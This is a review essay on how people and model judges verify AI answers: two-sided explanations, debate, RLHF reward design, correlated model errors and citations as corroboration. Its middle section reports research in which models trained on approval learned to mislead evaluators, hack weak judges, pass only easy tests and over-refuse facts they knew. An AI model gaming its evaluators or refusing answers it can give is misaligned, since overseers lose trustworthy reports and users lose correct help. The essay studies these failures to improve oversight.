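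Part of the confusion comes from how the researchers measure "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong rather than the share of wrong answers that people accept. By their measure, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, and lowest among those who saw two-sided explanations, at 40.9%. The other three groups were in between, so no type of explanation increased false trust over the bare answer.

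All these differences could be due to chance, because each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 95% interval for how much two-sided explanations change the acceptance rate for wrong answers runs from a fall of 21 percentage points to a rise of 7.

The more promising result for two-sided explanations is that people who read them were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a higher d′), with no change in their bias toward accepting answers (c). People who read reasoning traces had a similar d′ but accepted answers more readily. Compared with them, readers of two-sided explanations accepted about seven fewer wrong answers in every hundred but also rejected about seven more right ones. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, two-sided explanations are therefore better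 than traces only when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The value of two-sided explanations may also depend on what the reader knows. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, it was 61.5% with two-sided explanations and 80.0% without any explanation. These are subgroups of an already small study, but a case against the answer could plausibly make someone doubt an answer they were right to accept.

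In one two-sided explanation from the paper's appendix, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but didn't identify an actual one. A reader who notices that the objections are hypothetical has some reason to trust the answer, but one who sees only a long list of possible errors may reject it.

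Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided post-hoc explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the actual reasoning traces in only 56.5% of cases. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. However, they judged only 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't. Perhaps the traces for wrong answers were harder to follow, so a confused reader had good reason to be suspicious.

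### Why hearing the other side could help

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier fact-checking experiment that also compared one-sided and two-sided explanations. Eighty people checked claims using a language model's explanations or search results. With one-sided explanations, they were about as accurate as with search results and took less time, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. This overreliance fell when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but people still did not do significantly better than with search results.

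Signal detection theory offers a reason why a second side might help. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is right. A judge who sees only one of them, right half the time, and sets the bar at the best place is correct with probability

Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point, so it is the reverse of the function z. A judge who sees both answers and picks the one that gives the stronger impression is correct with probability

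Φ(d′ / √2)

For a d′ of 1, accuracy rises from 69% to 76% because the second answer gives the judge more evidence. The formula assumes that the judge's errors about the two answers are independent.

Comparing two answers also removes the decision criterion, the bar an answer must clear to be accepted, because the judge has to choose one. If an explanation makes any answer look better by the same amount, giving each answer an explanation leaves the comparison unchanged. This may be the most valuable feature of an opposing case, since for most of the judges that Cai and colleagues tested, the main effect of explanations was to lower that bar.

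But comparing two answers can only amplify the judge's existing ability to tell right from wrong. If d′ is zero, the judge chooses between them at chance. If d′ is negative, as it was for the odd facts in Kim and colleagues' experiment, comparison makes the judge slightly worse.

### Debate and consultancy

A two-sided explanation usually has one author, who may put more effort into one side. Debate gives each answer its own advocate and lets the advocates reply to each other. Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people, or weaker models, to judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles reading a one-sided explanation from an AI, except that a user can usually hope the AI is right more than half the time.

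In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate the answers to questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer that was correct half the time.

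In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%. With neither the debate nor the story, human judges were right 60% of the time and model judges 48%.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the researchers assigned the stronger models answers to defend, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Debate also beat having the judge answer without advice when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results of this comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

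These results fit the verifiability argument. A judge who can't read the story learns a lot from a genuine quotation, and each debater has an incentive to quote passages the other left out, so debate gives the judge evidence as well as arguments. On a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the information needed to solve it, so the debaters can add only reasoning, which the judge may not be able to assess. The large gains on hidden texts are therefore weak evidence of how debate would work for an answer that comes without a source.

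### When debate fails

Long before these experiments, psychologists studied when a group member who has the right answer can convince the others. Fok and Weld summarise four conditions that Laughlin and Adamopoulos identified. The group must share a language or set of rules for the problem. It must also have enough information to solve it. The other members must know enough to recognise a right solution. The member who has the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

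An AI debate can fail to meet any of these conditions. When two debaters disagree about who appears in a music video, each can offer a name and a detailed story. A judge who can't look up the answer can only compare how coherent the stories are. In a long technical argument, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. The unrefuted argument then looks much the same to the judge as a sound one.

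The wrong side may also have the better story. Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors heard both sides in full, yet their verdicts depended heavily on whose evidence came in story order. Using the same model to argue both sides should make them equally skilled, but some falsehoods are easier to defend than the truth. On Kim and colleagues' question about lungs and skin, for example, the debater who argues for lungs would start at a disadvantage and need a figure the judge can verify.

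Finally, both answers may be wrong, in which case a judge who has to pick a winner will accept a wrong answer however good the debate is. The judge could be allowed to reject both, but would then again have to decide how good a case needs to be, and two coherent cases could lower that standard just as one does.

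## Does training on judges' approval make wrong answers more convincing?

It can, especially when the right answer is hard both to find and to check. A model may then earn more reward by arguing well for a guess than by trying to get the answer right. The best-known experiment has serious flaws, but later experiments with model judges found a similar pattern.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and have a model judge score the answers directly.

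If coherent explanations impress the raters, the reward model learns to score them highly whether or not the answer is right. Some of the main model's wrong answers will happen to be more convincing than others, and training will favour those even if the model has no intent to mislead.

Suppose a model can respond to a hard question in two ways. It can try to work out the answer, which succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise produces an obviously muddled response. Or it can guess and argue confidently for the guess, which is easier but right only 20% of the time. The model gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if not.

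| | Work it out | Guess and argue |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 40% | 20% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 80% |
| Average reward for approval | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Average reward for correctness | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Training on approval would favour guessing, even though guessing halves the model's accuracy. Guessing scores higher than working out the answer once the judge accepts more than 45% of the wrong guesses. The incentive also depends on the model's ability. If working out the answer succeeded 90% of the time, it would score 0.84 and beat guessing.

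### Readers with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model on approval affects human judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the text, but it was usually far too long to read in that time. In the other task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

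For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such texts, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

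The table shows how evaluators responded to the models before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

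The models' true accuracy barely changed. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. The evaluators also tried at least as hard after the models were trained, using the full three minutes in the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training.

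Training seems to have made wrong answers more convincing partly by making the arguments for them more coherent. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing.

In a smaller follow-up, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

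### A model that couldn't see the text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut each text to a short opening passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from that passage. The reward model received none of the text, so it could score an argument only by how plausible it sounded.

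The critics then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, but gave both models the full text and used the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original training it had stayed at about 50%, which is chance with two options. When the critics cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

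Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That fairly describes many evaluations, but the paper presents the experiment as a test of standard RLHF and doesn't mention these limits. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

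Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the models in the other two rows of the table. They also did not repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether the corrected model's wrong answers were more convincing than before. Even if people accepted 70% of them, as in the original experiment, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with about 24 before training, because the corrected model gave fewer wrong answers.

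The original result is best read as showing what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on being right. The critics agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that the problem has already appeared in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. Flattery is a related failure. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

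### Training against a model judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems for which they had all the information they needed. Their only reward was approval from a model judge that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The table shows results on new problems before and after 150 training steps for three of the twelve pairings.

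| Model and judge | Answers accepted | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, 1B judge | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B model, 3B judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 1.5B model, 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

No pairing raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained about five points. The smaller model had no detectable gain, but its accuracy didn't collapse as it had under weak judges, so the judges' rewards caused those losses.

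In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted the solution. Better judges accepted fewer such mistakes, but during training even the 7B judge went from accepting about a fifth of the models' wrong answers to accepting about half.

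These models are very small by current standards, and mathematics doesn't require a model judge. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar split on tasks that no program can check. As training went on, its models received higher scores from an ordinary model judge but lower scores from a separate judge used as the standard.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by contrast, claims that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. That robustness may depend on whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In one test, a grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers. The models learned to give rewarded wrong answers to the training questions, but on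 new questions the grader would have rewarded only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, which is what chance would produce.

When the grader rewarded long answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Longer explanations make people more confident, so this training could make wrong answers on any subject more convincing. A coherent style of explanation might carry over to new questions in the same way, but the answers in this study were short and mostly had no explanations.

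Judges can also train a model to be too cautious. One strict judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 right answers about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. After training with this judge, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, even on new questions. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of these capitals right.

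### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on a far larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models that argued for an assigned position, and measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale. They also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

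Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows what happened to persuasion and accuracy under different changes.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Instruction to focus on facts and evidence | +2.3 points (all models) | 78% → 62% (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
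| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | No significant change | +4.9 points |

According to the abstract, methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy". This holds for the first three rows, although the loss in the first is small. But among open models with the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy.

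The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of checkable claims mattered more, and models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

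Political persuasion differs from explaining a factual answer. Most political positions have no reference answer, so accuracy here refers to the supporting claims, not the conclusion. People can change their minds about a policy for good reasons, whereas accepting a wrong factual answer is always a mistake. The models also had to argue for whatever side they were assigned, while an assistant normally explains the answer it has reached. The results show that selecting for persuasion can lower the quality of the evidence a model offers, but not how often people would accept wrong factual answers as a result.

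An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to that question. Assistants argued for assigned answers to factual questions, and they were no more persuasive when the answer was true. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest advantage for true answers.

### Rewards from automatic checks

The simplest solution is to have a program, rather than a judge, check the answer, so that a wrong answer gets no reward however convincing it is. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives two cases where this works well: mathematics problems, where the program can compare the final answer with a reference answer, and code, which it can run against tests.

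But the reward works only if the check is good. Wen and colleagues' programming model also had an automatic reward, based on two easy tests, and it learned to write programs that passed easy tests but failed others. Checks can also be too strict. In *TruthRL* (2025), replacing a model judge with a simple rule-based check led the model being trained to decline most questions. One likely reason is that fixed rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

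Checking only the final answer also doesn't keep the explanation readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

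### Explanations that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The training alternates between two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The main model earns reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier also finds convincing.

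The main model also writes deliberately wrong solutions to help train the verifier. In the next round, the verifier trains from scratch on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

In the earlier example, rewarding only answers that are both right and accepted would give 0.36 for working out the answer and 0.18 for guessing. Convincing text would still increase the reward, but only when the answer is right.

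Over several rounds, the model's accuracy rose, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as before training, and more of them were right. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that writing for a small verifier also helped human readers. But the model remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a gap they call a "legibility tax". The method also failed when the verifier was as large as the main model, or ten thousand times smaller, though better settings might have helped.

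Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose using two models to avoid this loss of accuracy. One learns to solve problems as accurately as possible, and the other, the translator, rewrites each solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. The rewritten solution is a post-hoc explanation, so its value depends on whether the translator keeps the solver's mistakes visible or hides them. Kim and Lee designed the training to favour faithful translations.

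### Tasks without an answer key

Kirchner and colleagues' method needs known answers, as automatic checks do, so neither directly covers proofs in ordinary language, questions that deserve partial credit, research reports or advice about unusual medical cases. A verifier trained on mathematics might be useful on such tasks, but their experiment didn't test that.

For short factual questions, a model may not need an outside judge. Yue and Vance sampled each model's answers before training, then rewarded the model for giving its most common answer and for saying "I don't know" when its answers disagreed. On new questions, this worked about as well as training with the answer key. This method doesn't reward persuasive explanations, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently, and it is hard to apply to long answers, which rarely match each other.

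For open-ended writing, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to recognise answers that resemble a set of good examples, and keeps retraining it as the main model improves. The main model learned to write medical research grant abstracts that both AI judges and human experts mistook for real ones more often than they did abstracts from leading models. An abstract can pass that test even if the research it proposes would never work.

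## Does demanding independent corroboration work for AI answers?

Independent corroboration works best when it comes from outside language models: a source someone opens and reads, an answer somebody else established, or a test that has been run. Agreement from the same model or from other models is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models often make the same mistakes.

### What courts count as corroboration

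The best-known English definition of corroboration comes from *R v Baskerville* (1916), which requires independent testimony that connects the accused with the crime. Following that case, the Supreme Court of Canada said the evidence must be independent of the complainant. Perjury is one of the few English offences that still require corroboration. In *Regina v Cooper* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a witness's own business records could not provide it, because they could serve as evidence only if the witness produced them.

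Scotland goes much further. In *Reference by His Majesty's Advocate against CLB* (2023), the High Court of Justiciary restated the general rule that a court can't convict anyone of a crime on one witness's testimony alone. Corroboration can come from a second eyewitness, or from facts and circumstances that another witness describes.

Critics object that very weak support can satisfy a formal rule like this. In the 2023 case, the trial judge gave the jury the standard direction that corroboration doesn't have to be more consistent with guilt than with innocence, as long as it supports or fits with the direct evidence. In the High Court of Justiciary's *References by His Majesty's Advocate against PG and JM* (2024), the prosecution cited earlier cases for the view that after a positive identification "very little else was required". Even with corroboration, though, the jury must still find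 the case proved beyond reasonable doubt.

The 2024 case also changed what counts as a separate source. From 1937, judges had told juries that a complainer's statement to someone soon after the alleged crime showed only that the account was consistent. The case reversed that rule, according to the *Statement on Lord Advocate references to the Court of Appeal* from Scotland's prosecution service (COPFS), so a prompt statement can now corroborate the same person's evidence in court. One judge warned that this effectively removes the need to corroborate who committed the crime, according to Scottish Legal News' *Sexual offences*.

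If a witness told their story soon after the event, they are less likely to have invented it later. But a witness who was honestly mistaken from the start would have told the same story. Asking a language model the same question twice has a similar limit, because the model can repeat its mistake.

### Two witnesses, or one witness twice

Suppose a witness is three times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a probability of 50% to 75%. If a second, equally reliable witness independently makes the same claim, the ratios multiply to 9 and the probability rises to 90%. If the second witness only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 3, because the repetition would have happened whether or not the claim was true.

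Partial copying lies in between. In the table, each witness working alone reports the fact 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

| How often the second witness copies the first | Combined ratio when both report the fact | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 90% |
| A quarter of the time | 5.25 | 84% |
| Half the time | 4 | 80% |
| Always | 3 | 75% |

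Copying a quarter of the time already removes more than half of what the second witness could have added to the ratio. In general, the second witness's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

For an AI answer, the concern is the lower probability, which is the chance that the check repeats a mistake the model made.

Philosophers have studied the same problem while asking whether coherence is evidence of truth. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis argued that even fairly unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently, since they would be unlikely to invent the same details. According to Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005), this argument works only if the witnesses are at least somewhat independent and each has some credibility alone. Individual credibility matters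 because ten independent reports that each have a ratio of 1 still have a combined ratio of 1. Olsson also proved that, even when both conditions hold, no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true.

A coherent explanation from a language model does not meet the first condition, because one model generated all of its statements, each to follow from the ones before.

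### Six possible checks

The table ranks the usual candidates from least to most independent.

| Check | What it shares with the answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own explanation | The same model, and usually the same mistake | The model can often defend a wrong answer as well as a right one |
| A second answer from the same model | The same training | A stable mistake comes back |
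| Another model's answer | Much of the same training text, and similar training methods | Both models prefer the same tempting wrong answer |
| A cited source | Its content may be independent, but the model chose it | It may not exist, may not support the claim, or may be wrong |
| A reference answer | Nothing, if people established it separately | The answer key may contain errors |
| A test that runs | Nothing, if the model didn't write the test | The test may cover only easy cases |

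A more independent check isn't always more accurate. A strong second model may be right more often than a web page, and even the last two checks can fail, as happened with Cai and colleagues' imperfect answer key and Wen and colleagues' easy tests. A test also isn't independent if the same model writes both it and the program, because a model that misunderstands the task can build the misunderstanding into both.

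### A model that agrees with itself

A model can consistently give the same wrong answer, so getting the same answer twice doesn't show that it is correct.

Having a model check its own work doesn't avoid this problem. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. They used tests like this, covering 491 concepts, to score each model's self-consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

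Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-consistency scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after the analysis adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. In the statistical model, a score 0.3 higher was associated with about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

That is weak evidence that consistency itself is harmful. The comparison is observational and covers only ten models. Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it, and the overall link weakened substantially when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests. A model that tends to say yes would also score as self-consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. Still, treating a model's approval of its own work as a safety check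 assumes that approval is a sign of being right, and here greater self-consistency was associated with more of these medical mistakes.

### Different models, same mistakes

A second model's agreement would be good evidence if its mistakes were independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with answers from 71 models and the other from 349. On the 71-model leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. They did so 60% of the time. On the 349-model leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

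Suppose a second model agrees with 90% of the first model's right answers and is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong. If it chose at random among three wrong options on the questions both get wrong, it would repeat about 17% of the first model's mistakes. Agreement would then be 5.4 times as likely when the first model is right as when it is wrong. If it instead chose the same wrong option as the first model on 60% of those questions, it would repeat 30% of the mistakes, and the ratio would fall to 3.

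Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. The questions may explain part of this, since the ones that strong models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. If the key is wrong and the strong models all give the true answer, they will all be marked wrong and appear to share a mistake.

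These shared mistakes mislead model judges even when the answers come without explanations. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

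More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough.

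Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that they fail on different questions. To predict which models would share errors, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the writing of 38 models. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when a program compresses them together. Pairs whose texts shared fewer patterns also shared fewer errors on separate benchmarks. The measure of shared errors, which is 0 at chance level, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. It barely changed when the pairs were sorted by how much their texts differed in meaning. The compression measure could help someone choose a second model, but even the least similar pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance.

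### How many votes is a panel worth?

Some evaluations use a panel of model judges and take a vote. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The result can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are. With a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

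Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) did the same for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that picked the better of two responses.

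| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If nine judges of that ability had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Across all 1,000 items, the panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge (71.8%). On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel.

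Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers that were marked wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed, so several models could share a defensible minority reading. Mistakes in the answer key could also affect the figure for the three leading models. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, which leaves so few errors that a handful of these mistakes could make up a large part of the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key barely affected their estimate for the ten open judges, but those judges were wrong far more often than the three leading models.

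A panel with few effective votes can still outperform each of its judges, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. The three leading models were right 93.3% of the time when they voted together, compared with an average of 92% individually. But more independence doesn't always make up for less ability. Adding five weak open models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was still below the 93.3% of the three leading models.

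The danger is counting the votes as separate pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons between better and worse responses on one type of question. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the comparisons when they counted every vote separately, but in 52% when they counted each question only once.

Showing a panel of judges an AI's explanation adds another source of shared error. Most of the judges tested by Cai and colleagues became more lenient when they read an explanation, so a plausible defence of a wrong answer may persuade several judges at once.

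### Links that most people never opened

A published source can provide evidence that doesn't come from a language model. In their experiment with the invented AI "Theta", Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of adding three links to a response. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta, and the d′ and c calculated from those rates.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
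| Bare answer: agreement when right | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Bare answer: agreement when wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Bare answer: d′ | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| Bare answer: c | −0.61 | −0.55 |
| With explanation: agreement when right | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| With explanation: agreement when wrong | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| With explanation: d′ | −0.17 | 0.10 |
| With explanation: c | −0.86 | −0.79 |

When answers came without an explanation, links cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points (95% interval roughly 3 to 17 points, if we treat the responses as independent) and raised agreement with right ones. Explanations had mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Links barely changed that willingness, but they made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even with links, though, people did little better than chance.

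The benefit was smaller when the response also had an explanation, with a fall of about six points that could be due to chance. People opened links slightly less often when they had an explanation to read, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one in all four responses that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to get the answer right, so we can't attribute the whole difference to opening links.

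Links also made wrong answers look better to people who took them as a sign of quality. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised the average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and participants' confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

In the preliminary study, where participants talked a researcher through their decisions on a video call, they opened sources in 64% of cases, compared with 26% in the main experiment. Being watched probably made them open sources more often. People can use sources well when they look at them. One participant asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer at first but found the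 mistake after checking the sources.

### Do the citations support the claims?

The links in that experiment were better than users can count on. Kim and colleagues found that all of them were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Even the links attached to a wrong answer usually led to correct information, so opening one could reveal the error. We don't know from this experiment what happens when the source is missing or repeats the mistake.

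AI systems sometimes invent sources, and sometimes cite real ones that don't support their claims. Kim and colleagues mention a medical case study in which ChatGPT made up sources, and an evaluation by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) in which human raters checked the citations of popular search engines built on language models. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences these search engines wrote, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. These figures come from 2023 products, so they can't be used as error rates for current assistants, but they show why a link alone is weak evidence for a claim.

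A citation corroborates an answer only if the source exists, supports the claim it is cited for, and is correct. The source should also be independent of language models, because a web page that a model wrote may repeat the same mistake. Checking whether the source supports the claim is usually easiest, since the judge only has to compare one claim with one passage. This check would catch the unsupported sentences in Liu and colleagues' evaluation, which a judge could not reliably find by rereading the AI's explanation.

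A real, accurately quoted source can still mislead if the model searched until it found one that agreed. Suppose a web page has a 90% chance of supporting a true claim and a 10% chance of supporting a false one. If a page picked at random supports the claim, that support has a likelihood ratio of 9. But if the model checks ten independent pages and cites any that agree, it will find support for a false claim 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and for a true one almost always, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. A judge who searches without using the model's links avoids this problem.

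Requiring every AI answer to cite a source is therefore open to the same criticism as the Scottish rule. A model can meet the requirement with a link that merely fits the answer, and most readers won't open the link.

### When there is nothing outside to check

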